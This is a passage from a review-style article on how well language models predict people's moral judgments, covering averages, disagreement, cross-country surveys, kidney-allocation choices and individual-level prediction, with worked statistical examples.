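| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and disagreement | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

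With both controls in place, the gap is no longer statistically significant, and *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* concludes that unstable human judgments probably caused a large part of the models' poor performance. The estimated gap fell by more than half, which supports the complaint about the sentences. But the last interval runs from below zero to 1.08, the size of the original gap, so thirty pairs are too few to show that the gap has disappeared.

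The second control holds disagreement among raters constant. This fairly allows for the average being a less precise target when people disagree more, but the loss of precision is small. With a hundred raters per sentence, raising the standard deviation from 1.30 to 1.66 would increase the uncertainty of the average by less than 0.04 points, and the gap to be explained is 1.08. Most of what the control removes must therefore be something else, such as genuine disagreement about a hard case. A model that does badly on hard cases has a real fault, and the control hides it. The researchers concede this, and say their result "does not exclude difficulty-related model degradation".

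The clearest reworded sentences are the best evidence that confusion about wording doesn't explain all of the gap between people's ratings and the model's. These sentences make it obvious whether prisoners were rightfully or wrongfully convicted, or whether traps are for stray cats or for rats. People rated trapping cats at −2.78 and trapping rats at +1.24. GPT-4o-mini gave −3.96 and −1.59, so it also rated trapping rats higher than trapping cats, but still rated it as wrong.

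However, the same GPT-4o-mini reached 0.94 on the 72 rewritten scenarios, which would be surprising if it could only match surface wording. The two results could both be explained if a tiny edit to a familiar sentence misleads a model more than a newly written sentence does, because so much of the familiar one remains. Neither study tested this directly, and their prompts also differed. Schröder and colleagues gave example ratings first, while the reply's prompt contained only the scenario and the question.

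Newer models may well no longer have this problem. The reply's regression pools GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B with two older models and doesn't report each model's gap, so it can't show whether the newest ones do better on the disputed sentences. None of these studies includes a model released in 2026. Testing current models on a set of short, clear edits, and reporting how much each edit changed people's judgments, would probably settle the question.

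A language model could help researchers avoid writing confusing sentences. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each sentence correlated with people's own ratings at 0.81, up from 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-5's stated confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated to the size of its errors, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident where its errors were larger. Researchers therefore can't accept the high-confidence ratings and check only the rest against people's.

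Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that these papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios.

### Do the same factors move models and people?

Rewording a scenario at random shows whether a model reacts to changes. Psychologists usually want to know the effect of a particular factor, such as whether people judge a harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than when someone lets it happen. A model could match every scenario's average rating fairly well and still get such an effect wrong, because one factor often shifts ratings by much less than the gap between good and bad acts.

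In *MoCa*, an early test, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled each story with the factors that the original researchers had varied, such as whether a harm was the means to an end or only a side effect. They then compared how strongly each factor influenced the moral and causal judgments of people and models. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but the models gave the factors quite different weights than people did. All of those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding is now mainly a methodological warning that better overall agreement does not mean a model is responding to the same things as people.

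The best-studied example is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models including GPT-4o with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. On the dilemmas that set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

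In a follow-up, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", while people did not. Answering "no" recommends doing nothing if the question is whether someone should act, but recommends acting if the question is whether they should hold back, so a model with this bias can give opposite advice depending on the wording. The researchers compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this fine-tuning was the likely source of both biases. Asking each question both ways and averaging the answers could cancel much of the bias towards "no", but would not remove the omission bias.

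Models don't favour inaction in every dilemma. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's and Claude Sonnet's answers to a three-option version of the trolley problem with those of bilingual students from an earlier study. Among the students, 39.2% chose to do nothing, 34% to flip a switch and 26.9% to push a man. Both models chose to flip the switch. The models were probably trained on many discussions of the trolley problem, so their answers to it may be a poor guide to their answers on less familiar dilemmas. The students are also a narrow comparison group.

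Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which changes in framing, such as whether the agent harms someone in person or from a distance, moved models' moral judgments more than people's. The models belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. *A moral Turing test* uses variants from the same family to study whether people can tell a model's judgments from a person's.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier, on the self-driving car dilemmas. Like the website's visitors, the models preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. But in some cases models favoured less fit people over fitter ones, whereas visitors tended to save the fitter. Preferences about pets and numbers are among the strongest in the human data, so a model that matches them can agree with people on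 many dilemmas and still have a weaker preference backwards.

GPT-4o-mini's judgments shifted far too little when Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of a sentence, but the judgments of the models that Garcia and colleagues tested shifted too much when the framing changed. No single correction would fix both errors, so a researcher would have to check separately how a model responds to each factor.

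### The right direction and twice the size

Researchers have made the largest test of whether a model can predict how people's answers change on survey experiments in general, not on moral judgments alone. In a survey experiment, researchers show different groups of people different versions of a text and compare their answers. The effect of the treatment is the difference between two averages:

$$\text{effect} = \text{average answer}_{\text{treatment}} - \text{average answer}_{\text{control}}$$

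*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, draws on 70 experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments used nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. The paper's team described fictional Americans to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and had it answer as each of them would in each version of an experiment. The difference between the average answers to two versions was the predicted effect. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies were published, so it could not simply have repeated those studies' results.

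*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. It reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that the published study's predictions were generally in the right direction but about twice as large as the real effects. Human forecasters exaggerated in the same way.

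Doubling every effect does more damage than it may seem to. Suppose that the real effects in a set of experiments average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the predictions have a standard deviation of 8 points and correlate with the real effects at 0.85. All these figures except the correlation are invented. The mean squared error of the predictions is

$$8^2 + 4^2 - 2(0.85)(8)(4) = 25.6$$

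Predicting that no treatment would have any effect would be more accurate, with a mean squared error of 16. Halving the model's predictions lowers their error to 4.8. The model's information about which treatments work is therefore useful, but only after someone has used real experiments to find out how much to shrink its predictions.

A researcher who used these exaggerated predictions to plan a study would also recruit too few participants. The number needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so if the real effect is half as large as the model predicted, the study needs four times as many participants as planned.

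Halving GPT-4's predictions may not work elsewhere either. According to taz, they were much less accurate for 15 large studies that included field experiments. Judging a short moral scenario is more like taking part in a survey experiment than a field experiment, because it involves reading a text and reporting what you think. But the *Nature* figures are for social science as a whole, and we would need to analyze the moral experiments separately to know whether the factor of two applies to them.

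### Averages outside the United States

Nearly all the human ratings so far come from Americans. Models are noticeably worse at predicting the average answer in other countries.

For its second dataset, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* used the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys representative samples of at least 1,000 adults per country about family life and the roles of men and women. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) the 36 moral questions with fixed answer options and asked each model for the average answer in each of 32 countries. The survey's integrated dataset came out in August 2025, after both models' training data ended, so neither could have memorised it.

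Across countries and questions, GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60 and Llama's at 0.50. Both correlations are far below the 0.97 for American moral scenarios, but the comparison is unfair. The scenarios range from cruelty to rescue, while the survey questions are all about family life, so the survey averages probably vary less from question to question.

A correlation of 0.60 doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could predict how countries differ, either. As with the crowd baseline, a model could give the same 36 estimates for every country and still correlate with the actual answers by capturing the differences between questions. To test how well a model predicts what is distinctive about Japan, researchers would have to subtract the worldwide average for each question before comparing.

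Accuracy varied widely between countries. For GPT-4.1, the squared error was smallest for the United States (0.25) and largest for Japan (0.84), followed by Greece (0.81). The correlation was 0.78 in Sweden and 0.34 in Japan. Llama also did worst on Japan, where its correlation was 0.13, but it did best on India and South Africa. So one can't assume that models are more accurate for richer countries, or that two models will be inaccurate for the same countries.

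A larger study, *Moral stereotyping in large language models* (2026), found a more regular pattern. As Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass, and the results reveal a key*, explains, Aliah Zewail and colleagues used answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries to a questionnaire with six scales: care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer each question, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro models. Llama aside, these are models from 2022 to 2024. They measured the overall error for a country as

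$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6}(m_f - h_f)^2}$$

where $m_f$ is the model's estimate for scale $f$ and $h_f$ is the human average. A country gets a distance of 0.73 if the model is off by 0.3 points on all six scales, or if it is off by 0.73 on one scale and exactly right on the others.

The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral matters, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. For Western countries, they mainly overestimated concern for care and authority. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones. In a statement from UMass Amherst (2026), Zewail says that models portray such nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

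The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West, so language doesn't seem to be the cause. A different questionnaire, which covers seven forms of cooperation, showed the same pattern across 63 countries. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects cultural biases in the training data and in the further training that makes chatbots polite.

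The human data have weaknesses too. People answered the main questionnaire online, so participants in many countries may have been better educated and more connected internationally than their neighbours. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but not for these differences. If such participants think more like Westerners than their neighbours do, the models' errors for the general population could be even larger. Part of the gap between models and people could also come from how people use rating scales, since respondents in some countries agree more readily with any statement. A model that didn't account for this habit would underestimate their scores on every kind of moral concern, even if it was right about what they value.

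The questionnaire also asks how much people endorse broad values, whereas the American studies asked people to judge particular acts. A model might underestimate how much Moroccans care about purity and still predict correctly that they would condemn a politician who spends public money on his house. Researchers could check this by having people in Morocco, Nigeria and Indonesia rate the scenarios the Americans rated.

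## Do language models capture moral disagreement and indecision?

A model can predict a scenario's average rating exactly without showing that people disagree about it. Suppose a hundred people rate a mother who secretly reads her teenage son's messages because she fears he is taking drugs. The table shows how many people choose each rating, alongside two forecasts. All the numbers are invented.

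| Rating | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 10 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Forecast A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Each row has an average of exactly 0, so a test of averages would give both forecasts full marks. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the shares, tells them apart:

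$$\text{TV}_A = \tfrac12(0.05+0.10+0.17+0.02+0.70+0.04+0.18+0.10+0.04) = 0.70$$

$$\text{TV}_B = \tfrac12(0.03+0.05+0.07+0.06+0.20+0.04+0.08+0.05+0.02) = 0.30$$

Seventy of the hundred answers in forecast A would have to change to match people's answers, compared with thirty in forecast B. Even forecast B has a single peak at 0, while people's answers peak at −2 and +2. Researchers typically get something like forecast A when they repeatedly ask a model for its rating, and something closer to forecast B when they ask it how people's answers would vary.

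### Why repeated answers are too alike

When a researcher repeats a prompt, the model's probabilities for the possible answers stay the same, and each run samples one answer from them at random. People's answers to a moral question reflect differences in values and experience, but repeated runs vary only because of this sampling. The spread of the model's ratings would match a population's only if the model's probability of giving each rating equaled the share of people who would give it. Nothing in a prompt that asks for a single rating would make the two equal.

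Researchers can spread the answers out by raising a setting called temperature, $T$. If the model's own probability for answer $k$ is $p_k$, the program uses

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 2, a split of 98% to 2% becomes 87.5% to 12.5%. But this happens to every such split, whether or not people disagree about the case.

Raising a model's temperature can make its answers more varied but no longer dependent on the moral question. In the kidney study *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between eight types of patient. At a temperature of 1, the most favoured type won all its comparisons and the least favoured won 1%. At a temperature of 2, every type won between 46% and 53%, as if the model had ignored the patients' descriptions.

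### Asking for the distribution

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* compares repeated sampling with four methods that ask models directly about people's answers. It tests them on the same 144 original and rewritten scenarios it used for averages. The last four columns give each model's average total variation distance from people's answers, so lower is better.

| Method | How it produces a distribution | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
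|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The model rates the scenario 500 times | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Proportions | The model estimates the share of people choosing each rating | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | The model estimates both, and a program draws 1,000 ratings from a bell curve that fits them | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Expanded moments | The model also estimates how lopsided the ratings are, how heavy the tails are and whether there are two peaks | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
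| Hybrid | A program averages the distributions from "proportions" and "mean and standard deviation" | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Repeated sampling was the worst method for every model, but the best method varied. The mean and standard deviation worked best for GPT-3.5, and the hybrid worked best for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-5, proportions and the hybrid tied for best. For Qwen, the mean and standard deviation had the lowest total variation distance, but expanded moments had the lowest earth mover's distance, which also counts how far apart the answers are. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. A researcher with a new model wouldn't know which method to use without some human answers to check against.

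The comparison is somewhat unfair to repeated sampling, because that prompt asked for the model's own moral rating while the others asked about people. The second dataset, an international survey about family life, largely removes this problem because the repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. GPT-4.1's distance from the worldwide distribution was still 0.52 with repeated sampling, compared with 0.13 when it estimated proportions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the distances were 0.55 and 0.24. Persona prompting, which described 500 real respondents from each country to Llama, gave a distance of 0.37. Descriptions of people therefore added useful variety, but asking for proportions worked better and needed far fewer queries.

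The bell-curve method poorly represents groups that split into two distant camps. If half of a group answers +3 and half answers −3, a model that correctly estimates the mean as 0 and the standard deviation as 3 would produce an almost flat distribution, with a total variation distance of about 0.8 from the actual one. The method's average score is probably good because few of the 144 scenarios divide people this way.

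Much of the improvement could also come from spreading answers by a similar amount in every scenario. People's ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.32 on the original scenarios and 1.37 on the rewritten ones. A program that used a standard deviation of about 1.35 for every scenario would probably beat repeated sampling too, without any information about which scenarios are contested. The five methods do not include this more demanding baseline.

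The models do have some of that information. Their estimates of each scenario's standard deviation correlated with the actual values at 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for GPT-5. GPT-5's estimates therefore account for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in disagreement between scenarios. Some of the rest is sampling noise in the human ratings.

### Confidence is a better guide to disagreement than to error

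The GPT models' confidence in their moral ratings poorly predicted their errors, but it was lower where people disagreed more. The correlation between confidence and disagreement ranged from −0.22 for GPT-3.5 to −0.44 for GPT-5.

The weak link between confidence and error may be partly due to the wording of the question. A model could be confident that an act is wrong without being confident about how Americans would rate it. In the family survey, the researchers instead asked how confident the model was in its estimate of the average answer. Llama was then slightly more confident where its errors were smaller (a correlation of −0.22), but GPT-4.1's confidence was still almost unrelated to its errors (−0.04). On the 36 worldwide averages, GPT-4.1 was more confident where its errors were larger.

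Predictions of the whole distribution gave mixed results too. Where GPT-5 was more confident, its estimated proportions were more accurate, but where GPT-3.5 was more confident, its estimates were less accurate. A researcher could use low confidence as a rough sign that people disagree, but should not assume that a confident prediction is accurate.

### Real dilemmas and the values behind the verdicts

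Short scenarios leave out most of what people argue about in everyday disputes. The 1,618 dilemmas that Russo and colleagues took from a Reddit forum are longer. They came with 51,776 verdicts, about 32 each, and every verdict included a written reason. The researchers asked ten language models for as many verdicts as people had given. With only two possible verdicts, the total variation distance is simply the gap between the shares who called the behaviour acceptable:

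$$\Delta = |P_{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})|$$

The best GPT models had an average gap of 0.25, and the Claude models 0.28. Drawing the answers from a mixture of all the models reduced the gap to 0.22. Models asked to answer as forum members of a particular age and gender did slightly worse than the best GPT models without personas.

The gap grew as people agreed less, reaching about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the mixture on the most evenly split dilemmas, because the models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable". Chance explains some of this gap, since two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average. Even so, someone who knew only that a dilemma was contested could have guessed a 50–50 split and been within 0.10 whenever the majority was below 60%.

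Forum users choose which posts to answer and can read one another's verdicts, so their split may differ from the general public's. A model's predictions could be wrong about the forum's split but closer to the public's, or the reverse.

The models' reasons are also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each reason, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values in the models' reasons and 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

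The researchers also measured diversity by entropy, on a scale where 0 means that only one value appears in the reasons and 1 means that all values appear equally often. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, and the difference was larger on contested dilemmas. Writing style could explain part of the difference, because thousands of forum users phrase their reasons in their own ways, while a chatbot tends to reuse the same vocabulary.

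To correct the problem, Russo and colleagues developed *Dynamic Moral Profiling*. For each topic, they calculate how often people cite each of the 60 values. A program then draws a random profile from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 100%, and puts the profile's main values into the prompt. One profile for a family dispute might emphasise honesty and care, and the next freedom. The model gets a new profile for each answer, whereas ordinary repeated sampling reuses the same prompt.

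Russo and colleagues report that the method improved alignment by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. If the first figure is a reduction in the gap between shares, a gap of 0.25 would shrink to about 0.09. A 13.1% increase would raise the models' diversity score from 0.46 to 0.52, a little over halfway to the human score. But the method relies on reasons that people gave, which the unaided models did not have, so the gain reflects the benefit of adding human data to the prompt. Researchers would have to collect such data before using the method on an unfamiliar topic.

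### Kidneys and coin flips

People can disagree without being undecided, as when half of a group firmly chooses patient A and the other half firmly chooses patient B. They can also agree because they are all undecided and would rather flip a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, which researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Mozilla.ai presented in June 2026, tested language models for both disagreement and indecision.

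The models date from 2024 and 2025. Each model first made 14 choices between two patients, and repeated the set 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. On average, 17.3% of people went against the majority choice. The models departed from their own usual choices 0.2% (Llama-3.3-70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time.

The researchers argue that it is fair to compare one model with a crowd of people because an organisation would probably put the same question to a single deployed model many times. A patient who narrowly loses under such a model would lose every time, whereas some human decision-makers would have chosen that patient.

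A second experiment compared the models with 289 people on eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The models agreed with people about the best two types and the worst two, but several decided the rest by a single attribute. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker.

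People also usually prioritised age, but they made exceptions. With hypothetical weights of 2 points for youth, 1.5 for light drinking and 1 for good health, a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks would get the kidney over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer, by 2.5 points to 2. A rule based only on age would give it to the younger patient, no matter how many other factors favoured the older one.

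The attribute that decided a model's answer could change with the test format. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when the prompt included their earlier answers, but decided strictly by age when the researchers removed those answers. Neither priority should therefore be treated as a model's settled moral view.

To test indecision, the researchers repeated the 14 choices with a third option, flipping a coin. People took this option at a fairly even rate across the choices, while the models rarely took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

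Hadi Hosseini, who led *Who Gets the Kidney?*, suggests that people may flip a coin "because they don't want to accept agency". If he is right, some people who choose the coin may think one patient has a stronger claim but not want to be responsible for the decision. A model that matched how people weigh the patients' claims, but not their reluctance to take responsibility, would choose the coin less often than they do.

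### What fine-tuning repaired

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models with low-rank adaptation. This method leaves a model's original table of weights, $W$, unchanged and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, narrow table of numbers and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, the correction needs only 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

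The training data were 30 choices from each of 132 people, and the test data were ten other choices from each person. The table gives the percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Two patients: before | Two patients: after | With coin: before | With coin: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
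| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning improved every language model and brought the models' preferences about drinking and dependents closer to people's. But the best one only matched a decision tree and a small neural network trained on the same choices. A language model's general knowledge seems to have added little for patients described by three attributes.

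None of the models chose to flip a coin before fine-tuning. They often did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompt didn't identify the person. A fairer test of whether a model can predict which cases cause indecision would compare its rate of coin flips on each question with the rate among many people who answered it.

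### Several orderings in one set of answers

Some models give varied answers to moral questions, but their answers don't necessarily vary in the way people's do. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models which of two Moral Machine characters a self-driving car should sacrifice. The answers sometimes formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it usually sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

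Random slips around a single ranking don't easily produce this pattern. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of choosing character $i$ over character $j$. If one ranking with independent noise explains the answers, then whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least 50%,

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

Models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly all the tests. Mixing several rankings can produce such cycles, even if each ranking is consistent. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

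$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi_k$ is the weight of ranking $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a purely random choice, $\theta_{ik}$ is character $i$'s score in that ranking, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

The researchers fitted the same mixture to the choices of human Moral Machine visitors. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women, and a third has the remaining 15%. These are shares of comparisons, and one visitor's choices could draw on more than one component, so the weights do not show that 26% of visitors favour high-status people.

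A single number summarises how evenly the weight is spread:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

The measure is 1 if one ranking has all the weight. It was about 2.57 for the human data and ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B among the language models. The highest figure is doubtful because the method allowed at most five rankings and became less reliable in simulations with five.

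Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which correlated at 0.68 with the largest human component, so the model resembled one part of the human data and missed the rest. Gemma 3 12B had nearly two effective rankings, but neither matched the two main human ones. Having several rankings can also reflect confusion. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective rankings when asked which of two American cities had more people, even though that question has a correct answer.

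On held-out pairs, the mixture usually predicted the language models' choices at least as well as a single ranking did. That test did not include the human choices, so the only evidence for several human rankings is how well the mixture fits those choices. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't fully distinguish multiple rankings from noise that affects related comparisons together.

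### Is the prompt to blame?

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* argues that some of the apparent narrowness comes from asking models the wrong question. In its experiments, asking GPT-5 for proportions instead of repeated ratings halved the distance between its answers and people's. The model was the same in both cases, so it must already have had some information about how people's judgments vary that repeated sampling failed to extract.

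Russo and colleagues and the kidney researchers asked their models for verdicts, not for the percentage of people who would give each verdict. Their results show that the models' answers are too uniform, but not whether the same models could have predicted the human split. Adding personas to the prompt did not fix the uniformity on the Reddit dilemmas, and four alternatives to the coin did not make the models as undecided as people.

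Even with better questions, a sizeable error remains, since GPT-5's best distance was 0.27. If a hundred people rated each scenario, sampling noise alone would give a perfect forecast a distance of roughly 0.1, and the rest would be the model's error. GPT-5 was the most recent model in that comparison, so newer models may do better.

A forecast of people's answers also does not change how a model behaves when someone asks it for a decision. A model might correctly predict that people would split 55–45 between two patients and still choose the same patient every time. To change that, its developer would have to build the forecast into the system, for example by having the model report the split before giving any recommendation.

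A researcher could separate disagreement from indecision by asking a model what share of people would choose each patient and what share would flip a coin. The researcher could then compare the model's estimates with the human answers to the 14 kidney choices.

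## Can a language model predict one person's moral judgments?

To predict one person's moral judgments, a model needs information about that person, because it can correctly forecast a 55–45 split between two patients without predicting which patient any particular person would choose. Researchers have given models a few demographic facts, the person's answers to other questions, or the transcript of a long interview, and some have trained models on individuals' answers. Demographic facts seem to add little to the crowd baseline. Long self-descriptions can add much more, though the best evidence for this comes from a survey of social attitudes, only some of which are moral judgments.

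### Seven facts about a person

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* includes a test of personas built from demographic facts. The researchers sampled 500 respondents from each of the 32 countries in the survey on family life. They told Llama-3.3-70B each person's sex, age, country, education, employment status, religion and how urban or rural their area was. The prompt asked the model to answer 36 questions as that person would, using only these facts. The researchers could compare 547,419 of the model's answers with the respondents' own.

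The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.28 and a mean squared error of 1.84, which means the typical error was about 1.4 points on scales such as 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The researchers report no crowd baseline, so the correlation does not show that the model could tell people apart.

The published figures do allow a comparison with an even cruder baseline, which answers 2.86 (the average human answer) to every question for every person. Its mean squared error would equal the variance of the human answers, $s_h^2$. The personas' error depends on the same variance:

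$$\text{MSE} = s_m^2 + s_h^2 - 2r\,s_m s_h + (\bar m-\bar h)^2$$

Here $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers, and the last term is small because those answers were only 0.23 too low on average. The researchers also report a regression slope of 0.37. If this is the slope for predicting people's answers from the model's, the human answers had a standard deviation about 1.32 times the model's, and solving the equation gives a human variance of about 1.56. If the regression ran the other way, the variance would be only about 0.89. Always answering 2.86 would therefore have been more accurate than the personas.

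This comparison is a little unfair to the personas, because they had to choose one of the options on the scale, while the constant, 2.86, is a safe value near the middle. Rescaling the personas' answers would reduce their error to about 1.44, which is 8% less than the constant's. But some of that 8% probably comes from predicting differences between questions and between countries, so even less comes from predicting differences between individuals.

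India and South Africa were among the five countries with the largest errors in predicting individual answers, although Llama had predicted those two countries' average answers better than any others. People there may disagree with one another more, which would increase any predictor's errors. A crowd baseline for each country would have shown whether this was the reason.

### Predicting one answer from others

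A person's other opinions may predict their moral judgments better than their age or religion does. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how strongly they agreed with 64 statements about social issues. They then gave GPT-4o three or eight of a participant's answers and asked it to predict that participant's answer to another statement.

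If the statements were nearly identical to the target, the model could succeed by copying, so Ma and Powell also used statements whose meaning had little in common with it. Such statements can still be informative. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to agree that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

For comparison, a separate random forest was trained for each target statement. Each forest used the same three or eight answers that GPT-4o used and was tested on participants outside its training data.

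| Answers available to the predictor | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar statements | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar statements | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% |

GPT-4o was only about three points less accurate with dissimilar statements than with similar ones, so it wasn't relying mainly on similar wording. But Ma and Powell chose the dissimilar statements that correlated most strongly with the target in their human data. A researcher with no human answers to a new question would not know which statements to choose.

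The random forest was about four points more accurate throughout. Part of its advantage may come from training on other participants' answers, which showed how common each answer to the target statement was, while GPT-4o had to estimate this. Ma and Powell give a chance rate of 29.4%, but always predicting the most common answer to each statement would probably be more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy may therefore come partly from a good estimate of what most Americans think.

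*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) comes closer to moral judgment by predicting which moral values a particular person will see in a tweet. Its baseline is BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned without information about who gave each label. This model's F1 score averaged 62.6. A high F1 score means the model finds most of the tweets a person gave a particular label and wrongly includes few others. Adding a set of weights for each person raised the average to 72.8. The gain was largest for purity (56.3 to 72.9) and smallest for fairness (69.7 to 74.9).

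The baseline here works much like a crowd baseline, so the ten-point gain is good evidence that people's earlier labels help predict their later ones. But the method learns each person's weights from labels they have already given, so it can't predict how a stranger would label a tweet. Some of the gain may also come from differences in how readily people apply any moral label. And someone can recognise that a tweet appeals to purity without agreeing that the behaviour it condemns is wrong.

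### Accuracy and consistency

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) collected much more information about each person. An automated interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script by sociologists that covered topics from their life stories to their views on policing. The researchers put each person's full transcript in a prompt and asked GPT-4o to respond as that person would to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

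GPT-4o chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing one figure by the other gives the study's best-known result:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

The division makes some allowance for questions that people answer inconsistently, but it also raises the score of a predictor that has no information about the person. A version of the paper rewritten in autumn 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 as its main model, includes such a predictor, a crowd baseline that gives everyone the sample's most common answer to each question.

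The baseline was right 59.3% of the time, and participants now matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. These two figures allow a different calculation, which gives credit only for improving on the crowd:

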